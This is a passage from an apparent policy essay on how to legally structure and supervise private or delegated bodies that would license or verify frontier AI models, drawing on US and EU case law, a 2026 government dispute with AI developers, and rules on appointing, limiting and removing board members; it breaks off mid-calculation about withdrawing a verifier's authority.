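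The Supreme Court restated the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a private company to help work out how much telecommunications carriers must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's work. The Court replied that the company's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's consent, and that this was enough "regardless of how freely given". Because the test concerns what the agency could do, a supervisor that approved everything would satisfy the Constitution even though its review protected nobody.

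### Penalties that take effect before anyone reviews them

The courts disagree about enforcement. The horseracing Authority can open an investigation, demand records, search a barn, impose a fine and sue in federal court without asking the FTC. Anyone it punishes can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the FTC, and both can review the case afresh. But the penalty takes effect in the meantime unless one of them pauses it.

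Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, found this acceptable in *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025). The challengers had attacked the whole law at once, so they had to show that it could never operate constitutionally. The court answered with the example of a jockey filmed whipping a horse too much, a case in which nobody needs to conduct a search and the FTC can reverse the penalty. It added that the FTC could use its power over the rules to restrain the Authority's investigators, for instance by requiring them to ask permission first.

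The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on 11 June 2026 in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026). Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan's opinion described what happened to one woman before any public official was involved. Three private investigators came to her home, questioned her in a small room, and searched her barn and her mother's car. The Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for four years. She appealed but settled before the FTC ruled. Duncan compared the arrangement to a city that let car enthusiasts pull over and ticket speeding drivers, with the mayor reviewing the fines later, and reasoned that everyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law.

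Duncan also rejected the idea that the FTC could fix this with new rules. The statute gave the investigative powers to the Authority, and an agency cannot rewrite a statute. Anyone drafting an AI law can avoid this problem by writing the supervisor's control over investigations into the law.

Duncan has the stronger argument about investigations, which are costly and frightening even when they end in nothing. The Sixth Circuit has a fair point that a court should not strike down a whole system because parts of it might go wrong. Both sets of challengers asked the Supreme Court to review the cases, as did the federal government, which wants the Fifth Circuit reversed. The petitions were pending on 8 September, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the Authority as a private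 entity that proposes rules and helps the FTC enforce the statute. Accepting that description would largely decide the case in the government's favor.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled, at a preliminary stage, that letting FINRA expel a brokerage firm before the SEC reviewed the decision probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine. Expulsion would have put the firm, Alpine, out of business, because federal law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to ask for review had run out. It let FINRA's proceeding continue, because Alpine had not shown that the hearing itself would cause irreparable harm.

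When the court decided *Alpine*, the SEC could already rewrite FINRA's rules, remove its directors for cause, enforce the securities laws itself, and end FINRA's designation altogether. Duncan lists these powers as reasons why FINRA is under tighter control than the horseracing Authority, which the FTC cannot replace because the statute recognises that company by name. But Duncan expressly left open whether FINRA's arrangement is constitutional, and *Alpine* suggests that a power of withdrawal is not enough. Ending a designation deals with the body as a whole, but a firm facing a single ruinous decision needs a public official to reverse that decision, preferably before it takes effect.

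In the United States, a private body can legally hold governmental power only if it is subordinate to a public agency. The law leaves a good deal of room to protect the body from losing its designation, but much less to protect its decisions from being reversed. For example, a statute could let the agency easily reverse any individual decision but withdraw the designation only for serious misconduct.

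### What this would mean for an AI body

Under Thomas's plan for an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO), a model that failed a safety test would stay off the market while its developer appealed. Thomas gives the SRO's supervisor its own power to enforce the rules, partly to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine. After *Alpine*, that power may not be enough to satisfy the doctrine when a refusal keeps a company's main product off the market for months.

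An SRO's fine can be delayed until the supervisor has reviewed it, but delaying an SRO's decision to block a dangerous model would let the developer release the model just after it had failed its tests. Congress could avoid this by banning release until the supervisor approves it, and treating the SRO's test result as a recommendation. The SRO's finding would then have no legal effect on its own, and the model would stay unreleased during any delay. However, the supervisor would need staff who could judge a recommendation within days. If it approved every recommendation without scrutiny, the courts might accept the arrangement, but in practice the SRO would be issuing the licences.

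The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act look legally safer because they cannot block a release themselves. Their weak point is their access to a developer's records, because under Duncan's reasoning, demanding records is itself an act of enforcement. The government could answer that the developer hires the verifier and that only public officials can punish anyone. That is probably a good answer, but a developer with damaging records would still have a reason to contest it in court.

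A voluntary body, such as the one Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, holds no governmental power, so the doctrine does not apply to it. The doctrine would apply if Congress made the body's approval a condition of release. State bodies have to satisfy state constitutions, which limit private delegation in similar ways, as the Sixth Circuit notes. California's verifiers should face few constitutional problems as long as no developer has to hire one.

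### Who can dismiss a regulator

The law on public bodies has moved away from independence. In 1933 President Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, over policy differences, although the statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could limit the dismissal of commissioners in this way when a commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Independent federal agencies depended on that ruling for the next ninety years.

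The Supreme Court limited Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). The board's five members register, inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies, so it resembles the small expert body that some people want for AI. The SEC could dismiss board members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the President could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court held that these two layers of protection left the President with too little control. It struck out the lower layer, so that the SEC could dismiss board members at will, and left the rest of the system in place.

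*Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, began when President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the commission Humphrey had served on. After that decision, Gadinis writes, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Congress can still create an expert AI commission, but it can no longer stop a President from dismissing its members. This makes it hard to create Majone's trustee, whom the government cannot dismiss, inside the executive branch. The decision concerns federal officers, so a state could still protect its own commissioners from dismissal.

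This explains much of the enthusiasm for private boards, including that of Thomas and Gadinis. Gadinis offers international accounting standards as a model. A group of accounting bodies began writing them in 1973, and the SEC refused to recognise them until the group changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. The example is encouraging, but accounting standards become binding when governments adopt them. A body that only writes standards can have a great deal of independence because others decide whether to use them.

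A private board protects its members from the President only if courts agree that it is private, whatever the statute calls it. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was part of the government for free speech purposes because Congress had created it by a special law, for public purposes, and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Fifth Circuit treated the horseracing Authority as private because its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress acted, and because it chooses its own directors. By that reasoning, a body that AI companies set up and Congress later recognises is more likely to stay private than one that Congress creates.

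The two tests can conflict. In *Consumers' Research*, the FCC's power to appoint the company's board helped show that the company was subordinate. Under *Lebron*, the government's permanent power to appoint a majority of a body's directors helps show that the body is part of the government, in which case the President may also have the power to dismiss them. A designer who wants a private board would do better to establish subordination through review of its rules and decisions, and leave most appointments to someone outside government.

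Even a private board may not avoid the federal appointment rules for long. In *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, a Cato Institute article, Berry (2026) argues that when Congress gives governmental power to a private entity, its directors must be appointed in the same way as federal officers. The President must nominate the most senior officers, and the Senate must confirm them. A 2007 Justice Department opinion took a similar view of people with significant and continuing governmental authority. Duncan rejected the argument, largely because *Lebron* binds lower courts, and said that only the Supreme Court could replace *Lebron* with the 2007 opinion's approach. If it did, a private board would probably lose its main legal advantage.

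Thomas recognises a more basic problem. The law requires the private body to be subordinate to an agency, and the agency is now subordinate to the President. A President who cannot dismiss the board can still tell the agency to rewrite the private body's rules. Thomas would limit the agency's edits to subjects listed in the statute, require public comment and a reasoned explanation, and let courts settle disputes. These steps would slow a determined administration, but probably not stop it. As the Sixth Circuit points out, an agency that changes its policy must have good reasons and believe the new policy is better, but it need not prove that it is.

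Members of a private board are therefore much better protected against losing their jobs than against being overruled. Members who cannot lose their jobs can still say publicly that a model failed its tests, and a supervisor that wants to overrule them then has to do so openly.

### Congress cannot vote the authority back by itself

Under American law, Congress cannot reserve the power to end the designation quickly by a vote of one chamber. An immigration statute once let the Attorney General suspend a person's deportation and let either house of Congress cancel the suspension. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya whose visa had expired, won a suspension, and the House of Representatives voted in 1975 to cancel it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that such a vote changes people's legal rights and is therefore legislation, which must pass both houses and go to the President,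 who may veto it.

The Supreme Court said in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress also cannot keep a power to dismiss the people who carry out a law, except by impeachment. The case concerned an official whom Congress could remove by joint resolution.

In the earlier example of an agency that drifted from 5 to 7, a one-house veto would have let the House or the Senate undo the drift alone. After *Chadha*, both houses must act together, with either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. Congress can shift the burden to the body's supporters by giving the designation an expiry date. The designation then lapses unless both houses agree to renew it, and the President cannot preserve it with a veto. However, a good body may lose its designation because Congress is deadlocked, and developers who dislike the body could help cause that deadlock.

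### Europe limits the judgement a body can exercise

Under European Union law, whether a power can be delegated depends first on how much discretion the delegated body would have. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had two private bodies run a subsidy scheme for scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the payments demanded from it, and in 1958 the Court of Justice ruled in its favor. The court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it could check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because that would shift responsibility for policy away from the institution to which the treaty had given it.

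The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014. Legislation had given the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), a public agency, the power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in emergencies. The United Kingdom argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because the legislation limited it closely. ESMA could act only if there was a threat to the markets or to financial stability, with effects across borders, and national regulators had failed to deal with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies first, its measures lapsed unless it renewed them, and courts could review them.

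For frontier AI, the two approaches could lead to different bodies. An American statute could let a private SRO draft the rule on how much risk is tolerable, as long as an agency could change it. Under *Meroni*, a power to overrule the SRO would probably not make such a broad delegation lawful. A private European body could run a fixed test and report whether a model had refused enough dangerous requests. It would be much harder to authorize that body to decide whether a model's benefits outweighed a small chance of catastrophe. A public agency created by EU legislation would have more freedom if the legislation set conditions as tight as those imposed on ESMA.

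The AI Act mostly avoids the problem by keeping power with the European Commission, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models itself, through its AI Office. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to a dangerous model but cannot issue orders. This arrangement raises few legal difficulties, but it gives the experts little authority that could be taken back.

### Fable 5 and the charge of licensing by pressure

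Most of these rules are meant to keep delegated bodies under public control. But public control can also go wrong, as the events of June 2026 showed. In April, Anthropic had announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at finding ways into computer systems. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for frontier models. The relevant section expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

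Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Export controls restrict the supply of goods and technology to foreigners, but these led Anthropic to disable the models, so Americans lost access too. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked for this. Sam Altman described it as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. By the end of the month the government had lifted both sets of restrictions after what Thomas calls informal negotiations. It reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

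The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Center, a liberal think tank and persistent critic of Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the process, in which the government decided what requirements a model had to meet, who could use it early and when it could be released to the public, almost entirely in secret and without a statute written for the purpose.

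The charge is largely right about how developers now have to behave. OpenAI held back a broad launch at the government's request and went ahead after approval, two weeks after seeing what had happened to a competitor. It could legally have refused, but nobody knows what the government would have done, and few companies would want to find out with a model that was very expensive to train. In one respect the arrangement was worse than a licence, because a company refused a licence usually receives a decision it can appeal.

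The Defense Department had also been fighting Anthropic in court since February over an attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. Outsiders had no way to tell whether the export controls were a punishment or a response to Mythos, which was plainly good at hacking and might have alarmed even a government that had no dispute with the company. The Center imagines a President who approves one company's model and delays its rival's because the President's family has invested in the first. Secret criteria would make such favoritism hard to detect.

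A delegated body could make this harder by publishing its tests and applying them to everyone. But it would face the same pressure if the government could end its designation over an unwelcome decision. The government might never need to use that power, because the five or seven members of a licensing panel could change their decisions after seeing what happened to others, as OpenAI changed its plans after seeing what happened to another company.

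### Which safeguards would have helped

The usual protections are limited grounds, written findings, notice and judicial review. The June episode is a useful test of them, although none would have worked perfectly.

The strongest protection for a delegated body is a limit on the grounds for ending its designation, because a minister who merely dislikes a decision would then have to invent misconduct. But a ground such as "national security" or "the public interest" can cover almost anything, and legislators will be under pressure to include one in a frontier AI statute. A sensible compromise is to allow national security as a ground for overruling a decision about a particular model, but not for ending the designation of the body that made it.

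A written finding commits the government to a reason that others can check. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason did not match the evidence of how it made the decision. Findings can therefore expose a false reason, but they are much less useful against one that is sincere and foolish. The evidence about a model's hacking abilities may also be secret, in which case at least a judge should see it.

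Notice gives a developer or a delegated body a chance to correct a mistake before the government acts. In June, notice might have let Anthropic restrict the risky capabilities and keep the rest of the service running. A real emergency may not leave time for notice, so every serious proposal includes an exception, which an administration acting in bad faith will use. An expiry date, like those on the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, limits the damage because anyone who wants to extend the order has to defend it again after the alarm has passed.

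Courts can review even a private body's decisions once a public agency has approved them. On 1 April 2026 a federal court in Kentucky ruled for the operators of the Kentucky Derby and the Belmont Stakes in a dispute over the horseracing Authority's fees. According to Bloomberg Law's *Court Declares FTC-Approved Horse Racing Fee Framework Unlawful* (2026), the court found it arbitrary to base the fees on each state's total prize money, although the FTC had approved the method. An AI body funded by a levy could lose its income in the same way.

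Courts are slow, however. The first horseracing suits were filed in 2021, and five years later the Supreme Court had still not decided the central question. The restrictions on Fable 5 ended within weeks. In a dispute that short, the important questions are who has to go to court and what happens in the meantime. Under ARI's rule, the government must go to court to keep an emergency order in force, so officials would have had to justify the restrictions in June. If Anthropic had instead been given a right to sue, it would have had to decide whether to sue a government whose approval it would need for its next model.

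Export controls show the limits of attaching safeguards to a single legal power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary statute for challenging federal agencies, although constitutional claims remain possible. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, with its findings and hearings, an administration that wanted to act quickly could still use export controls instead. The Center for American Progress is therefore right to want disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model, whatever legal authority it uses. The Center also suggests a congressional override, but this would be weaker than it sounds because, after *Chadha*, an override has to be passed as a law, and the President who issued the order could veto it.

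Politics can also protect a body that deserves to lose its designation, as it did when a new administration restored a college accreditor that the previous one had cut off. Limits on withdrawal make this worse, because a supervisor that wants to do nothing can say that the grounds are not met. Courts rarely help. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), they have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law unless the statute provides a standard for judging it. A drafter who wants the power of withdrawal to remain effective under a government friendly to the body therefore has to include such a standard, for example by requiring the supervisor to act, or to publish its reasons for not acting, within a set time after specified facts come to light.

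## Appointing, limiting and removing the members

A delegated body can go wrong because of one or two of its members, and a principal that can limit or remove them may never need to change or withdraw the designation. The rules on appointment, terms and dismissal determine how easily the principal can do this, and how quickly a new government or a patient industry could take over the body.

Existing and proposed bodies differ widely in their rules for appointing, limiting and removing members. FINRA's by-laws set out one working arrangement in detail, and Thomas adapts it for AI. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would have a federal commission license frontier developers. The July 2026 text of SB 813 set out the membership of a California commission that legislators later dropped. In Europe, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*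 (2025) governs the scientific panel that advises the AI Office.

| | Seats | Who appoints | Term | Staggered? | Who can remove a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA board | 22 | Member firms elect seven; the board chooses the rest | Three years, at most two in a row | Yes | Two-thirds of the board; the SEC, for cause |
| Thomas's AI board | Not fixed | Developers elect industry members; the board elects independents | More than four years | Yes | Only the board |
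| ControlAI's commission | Not stated | The President, with Senate approval | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| SB 813 commission, July text | 7 | The governor four, legislative leaders two; the Attorney General also sits | Four years, renewable | No | Not stated |
| European Commission's panel | Up to 60 | The Commission | Two years, renewable | No | The Commission |

### How few people decide

A panel can usually act when a majority of its members attend, and a majority of those present can decide. On a panel of five, this means three members can meet and two of them can decide, while on a panel of seven the numbers are four and three. Large boards have a milder version of this problem. FINRA's quorum is a majority of the board, including at least half of the public governors, so on a board of 22, twelve members can meet and seven of them can decide.

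A statute can require licensing decisions to win a majority of all the seats, not just of the members present. Two members of a five-seat panel could then no longer approve a model by themselves. But every absence would count as a vote against, and a panel with two empty seats could act only if all three remaining members agreed.

Members will often have to sit out cases, because most experts in the field have worked for, or taken money from, one of a handful of companies. If each member independently has a one-in-five chance of being disqualified from a case by a tie to the developer, a full panel of five would lack a quorum in about 6% of cases, and a panel with one seat vacant in about 18%. For a panel of seven, the figures are about 3% and 10%. The true risk is probably higher, because a developer that funds a university laboratory may disqualify two members at once.

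The National Labor Relations Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. At the end of 2007 it was about to lose members, so it delegated its powers to a group of three, one of whom left within days. The remaining two decided almost 600 cases over 27 months. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that two members had no authority to decide those cases. If an AI licensing panel made the same mistake, a court could find its licences void when the models were already in use.

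The easiest precaution is to keep a list of substitutes. The European Commission keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants who narrowly missed a seat, and can use it to replace an expert it has dismissed. An American panel could also use such a list to replace recused members, provided that somebody other than the chair picked the substitute.

A large panel may still work in small groups, because dozens of people cannot easily examine a model together. The European panel reached its maximum of 60 members when the Commission appointed them in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). For each task, the Commission may name a lead expert and two contributors, so the working group may contain only three people, all picked by the Commission. The whole panel matters more when it wants to warn the AI Office about a dangerous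 model, which takes a majority of the members, or 31 votes. A request for a developer's confidential information needs the support of a third, or 20. A developer would struggle to corrupt that many experts, but an expert who is worried about a model may also struggle to persuade them in time.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected to SB 813, saying that no seven people could know enough to set standards for every use of AI. That objection was fair, since the bill covered health care and finance as well as frontier models. It is weaker against a body that oversees ten companies and a few kinds of catastrophic risk. Seven members with named substitutes and a professional staff seem better suited to that job than either five or sixty members.

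### Who chooses them

Splitting appointments among several offices makes it harder for one of them to control the body, but one office may still appoint a majority. Under the first version of SB 813 that the Assembly's privacy committee considered in July 2026, the governor would have appointed five of the seven commissioners. Encode, an advocacy group, wanted the legislature to appoint a meaningful share. The bill's author agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee appoint one commissioner each. The same amendments replaced the president of the state accountancy board with an accountant chosen by the governor, who would therefore still have appointed four of the seven.

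ControlAI relies on party balance, with neither party holding more than about half the seats plus one. A cap like this stops a President from appointing seven allies, but it does not require anyone to fill the other party's seats. The March 2025 dismissals that led to *Trump v. Slaughter*, for example, left the Federal Trade Commission with only Republicans.

Thomas would mostly keep elected officials out of the appointments. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each independent governor, who would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. The supervisor could veto the choice but would not have to confirm it. Someone else has to pick the first independents, so the statute would either name them or set up a selection committee drawn from industry, the supervisor, civil society and political representatives.

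This should produce people whom both sides respect, but it also gives industry a way to weaken the board. Thomas wants independents to outnumber industry governors by two or three. If the industry governors kept rejecting candidates, two or three empty seats would wipe out that margin. A deadline would fix this. If a seat were still empty when the deadline passed, the supervisor or a court would fill it from the nominating committee's list. Letting the departing member stay until a successor arrives, as FINRA does, also helps, but it lets whoever is blocking the successor decide how long that member stays.

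Elections for the industry seats raise a similar difficulty. Thomas prefers them to one seat per company because an elected governor would find it harder to push rules that favour a single firm. FINRA has enough firms for this to work. Its April 2026 election notice lists 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones, and each group elects three governors (FINRA, 2026). With only seven developers voting on every seat, four could cooperate to win them all. An AI body would need to reserve at least one seat for the smaller developers.

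Politicians can care more about whom they appoint to an agency when they expect to have less control over it afterward. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied more than 700 senior appointments to over 100 regulatory agencies in 16 west European countries between 1996 and 2013. Governments were much more likely to appoint people with ties to a governing party when the agency had more legal independence. No single office should therefore control the appointment of members who have strong protection from dismissal.

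### What counts as independent

The effect of a rule that independent members must outnumber industry members depends on how it defines independence. Thomas gives FINRA's board as twelve public and ten industry governors, and a FINRA press release also mentions twelve public seats. FINRA's board page lists eleven public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive, which would make the public governors only half of the 22-member board. If the public and industry governors voted as opposing blocs and one public governor were absent, the chief executive would have the deciding vote.

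A public governor must have no material business relationship with a brokerage firm or a self-regulatory organisation. This test covers only current relationships, so the eleven include a former chief financial officer of the brokerage firm Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. They may be excellent at the job, and people who have run such firms know where to look for trouble. Nevertheless, the *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, proposed a different slate of public governors to make the board more independent. The lawyers have an interest in a tougher FINRA, but others share the worry. The Council on Foreign Relations article uses the term "composition drift" for the way changing conflicts of interest among public members can pull a board away from the public's priorities.

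The definition is harder to write for AI, because people who leave a developer often keep shares in it. The European Commission bars panel members from working for or contracting with any AI provider during their term if this could affect their independence. They must also publicly declare other interests, including those of close family. A member with a large shareholding from an old job would have to disclose it, but the rule does not expressly require them to sell it. Disclosure is too weak for a body that issues licences, because one approval could raise the value of those shares by more than the member's salary. A sensible rule would require members to sell before taking office, and would treat research grants and free computing power from a developer as business relationships.

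Strict rules against taking developers' money may exclude people who have seen a frontier model being trained. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, which reviews the state's agencies, accepts some mixing of industry and public members. A standard clause in its *Sunset Commission Meeting* reserves about a third of a board's seats for the general public. SB 813 would have given two of its seven seats to AI businesses, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer. These arrangements are tolerable for a body that writes standards, since other people will see and criticise the result, but much riskier for one that decides in private whether a member's competitor may release a model.

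### How long they serve

If a body has *n* seats, and members serve terms of *T* years that end at even intervals, a seat falls vacant every *T/n* years. A newly elected government that needs to fill *m* seats for a majority will wait between (*m* − 1)*T/n* years, if it takes office just before a vacancy and can fill one seat at once, and *mT/n* years, if it takes office just after one.

With seven seats and seven-year terms, one seat opens each year, so a new government can appoint a majority in three to four years. With five seats and four-year terms, a seat opens every 0.8 years and a majority takes 1.6 to 2.4 years. For any odd number of seats, the middle of the range is half the term, so adding seats makes the wait more predictable without lengthening it on average. A designer who wants to guarantee that a four-year government can't appoint a majority through expiring terms alone therefore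 has to lengthen the terms, to more than nine years and four months on a seven-seat panel.

These figures apply if every member serves a full term. The Federal Reserve Board has seven seats and fourteen-year terms, so expiring terms give a President two appointments every four years. Trump filled four seats in his first term, because some were already empty and other governors left early. Members of an AI panel, who could earn far more at a developer, would probably leave early at least as often. Anyone who fills a vacancy should serve only the rest of the term, or the spacing between terms will gradually disappear.

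If members' terms aren't staggered, control of a body can change all at once. If California had appointed its commissioners at the deadline of 1 July 2027, all their four-year terms would have ended in mid-2031, about six months after the winner of the 2030 election took office. That governor could then have replaced a majority of the commission. The European panel's terms also end together, so the European Commission can replace every member every two years.

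Staggered terms protect a captured majority as well as an honest one, a drawback their supporters tend to overlook. If industry has gradually won over four members of a seven-seat panel, a reforming government also has to wait three to four years to replace them, unless it can remove them early or withdraw the body's authority.

Whoever controls renewal has influence over sitting members. A European panellist who wants to keep serving needs the Commission's approval at least every two years. The Commission also decides which tasks to pay for. It pays for those the AI Office has requested, so experts who prepare a warning on their own initiative may not be paid.

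Clare Leaver's 2009 study of American state commissions that set electricity prices found evidence of this kind of caution. When utilities' costs were falling, commissions whose members served shorter terms opened fewer price reviews, and customers paid more. Leaver's explanation is that a review could provoke a utility into complaining publicly, which might expose a regulator's mistakes and hurt their chance of another job. States with shorter terms may differ in other ways, so the study does not prove that term length caused the difference. But a licensing panel would face the same temptation to avoid complaints, and a developer that gets its approval has no reason to complain.

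The easiest way to punish a member for an unwelcome decision is to decline to renew their term, and a single long term removes that option. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board, for example, serve eight years and cannot serve again. The drawback is that the principal has to wait out a mediocre member's term, whereas with three-year terms like FINRA's it could decline to renew. For AI licensing, one term of seven or eight years seems the better choice because it protects members from being punished for their decisions in this way.

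### Where they go next

A member who cannot serve again has to find another job, and the best-paid ones may be at the companies the panel licenses. Studies disagree about whether the prospect of such jobs corrupts regulators.

Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 of the SEC's accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, apparently because winning showed employers their skill, though the study found some signs that those based in Washington had been more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, by contrast, found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit analysts who were about to join a company they rated had inflated its ratings, compared with those from other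 agencies.

The difference is probably due to who does the hiring. A law firm wants someone who can win cases, and it usually wasn't the target of that person's earlier cases. The examiners and analysts were judging their own future employers. A panel member who rules on one of perhaps seven possible employers is in much the same position.

A ban on working for a developer for two years after leaving would weaken the link between a member's decisions and any later reward from a developer. The European panel's independence rule covers only the term. The longer the ban, the harder it is to recruit members, since few people will take a job that makes them unemployable in their own field afterwards. The principal can pay former members during the ban. With seven seats and seven-year terms, about one member leaves each year, so a two-year ban would mean paying two former members at any time. At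 Thomas's benchmark for engineers' pay, that would cost $2 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of the engineering staff.

### The objection that there are too few experts

A serious objection to limits on terms and later jobs is that they force out the few people who understand the subject just as they become good at the work. The objection is stronger if the limits also exclude anyone who still has money in a developer. If nobody can serve twice, a panel of *n* members with *T*-year terms loses *n/T* members a year. Seven seats with seven-year terms need one new expert a year, and five seats with four-year terms need five every four years.

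Recruiting one new member a year seems manageable. The European Commission found 60 experts for its panel, but the panel is advisory and its members can keep their other work, so recruiting full-time members would be harder. Long terms help more than renewable ones because they reduce turnover without making members seek reappointment.

Most of the expertise should sit with the staff, who under Thomas's plan would do the drafting and auditing, while the board would only approve rules and settle disputes. Thomas wants board members who understand AI well, but thinks judgment and skill at adversarial oversight matter more than scientific distinction. He compares the role to an activist investor's. Staff would have no term limits, and engineers on loan from developers would help the drafting committees keep up.

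Expert staff and engineers on loan can only partly make up for a board's lack of technical knowledge. A board that cannot follow a technical argument will tend to accept whatever the staff recommend, and staff who expect to outlast every member will know this. Engineers on loan also return to their employers. A board of seven probably needs at least two or three members who could have run the tests themselves.

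### Removing a member

Legal protection from dismissal can do very little to keep officials in office. In a 1992 study of up to 72 countries, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared the legal independence of central banks with how often their governors changed. In Argentina the law gave the governor a four-year term, but governors customarily resigned when the government changed, and they lasted about a year on average. In developing countries, inflation tended to be higher where governors changed more often, but it had little connection with the banks' legal independence.

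Some of that relationship may run the other way, from inflation to turnover. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan studied 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation, political instability and elections all made a central bank governor more likely to lose the post early. A removal clause therefore restrains only a government that expects consequences for ignoring it or for quietly pressing members to resign.

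Thomas would let only the board remove its members, to protect them from a hostile President. This gives the supervisor less power than the SEC has over FINRA's directors, which could count against the body in a nondelegation case. The plan also depends on a large board. Under FINRA's by-laws, two-thirds of the governors in office can remove a governor for neglecting their duties or for any cause affecting FINRA's best interests, and the board is the "sole judge" of whether the cause is sufficient. With 22 governors, removal takes 15 votes, so neither the public nor the industry side can remove the other's members by itself.

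If removing a member takes a two-thirds vote, a panel of five needs four votes. If the accused member votes no, all the others must agree, so one friend can prevent removal. On a panel of seven, two friends can prevent it. Somebody outside a small panel therefore needs to be able to remove its members.

Requiring evidence of serious misconduct before a government can remove an official helps protect honest officials from invented charges, but it can also keep a dishonest one in office until the evidence is ready. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption authority barred Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the central bank, from his duties on suspicion of bribery. European law allows national central bank governors to challenge their removal at the Court of Justice, which annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of serious misconduct. A Latvian court convicted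 Rimšēvičs of bribery in 2023.

Several tools together can reduce that risk. Some disqualifications should need almost no judgement. A simple majority of FINRA's other governors can end a governor's term at once if the governor changes jobs and no longer fits the seat, and staying would upset the board's required balance. An AI panel could remove members in the same way for selling shares late or failing to declare a contract. If a member is suspected of corruption, the supervisor could suspend them on full pay for a fixed period and call in a substitute while an independent tribunal decides whether to remove them permanently. Under Texas law, a board's action also normally remains valid even if there were grounds to remove one of the members who took it, so a scandal about one person does not undo years of decisions.

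### When new members would not help

Removing a member works when the fault lies with that member. If one member has taken a bribe, hidden a shareholding or stopped attending, a replacement can take over the same files and staff and do the job properly. Withdrawing the whole body's designation would interrupt oversight of every developer to get rid of one person.

Replacing members helps much less when the problem lies in the body's income, staff or methods. If a verifier depends on one developer for half its revenue, a new director will face the same pressure as the last one. If the testing staff have grown used to accepting developers' own results, a new part-time board may never find out. In these cases the principal has to change the arrangement or give the work to someone else.

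A captured majority is an intermediate case. Dismissing four of the seven members, where the law allows it, would keep an honest staff in place and avoid waiting for staggered terms to end. But outsiders could not tell from four dismissals on the same day whether the government was rescuing the body or seizing it, and the government would also choose the replacements. The statute could instead have the independent nominating committee name temporary members, with a short limit on their terms.

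## Writing the grounds and the procedure for withdrawal

When appointing new members would not fix a body's faults, the principal has to end the body's designation, and the statute sets when and how it may do so. Drafters have to write these rules before anyone knows how the body will fail. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 have different rules, and both leave gaps that could let a failing verifier keep operating.

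### Judging a verifier by its conduct or its results

The grounds for withdrawing a verifier's authority can be its conduct, such as hiding a payment, or its results, such as a disaster involving a model it approved. The public cares more about results, but when disasters are rare, they provide little evidence about the verifier.

Suppose a competent verifier has a 2% chance each year that a client's model causes serious harm, a careless one has a 10% chance, and one verifier in ten is careless. After an incident, the probability that the verifier was careless is:

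(0.1 × 0.10) ÷ (0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 36%

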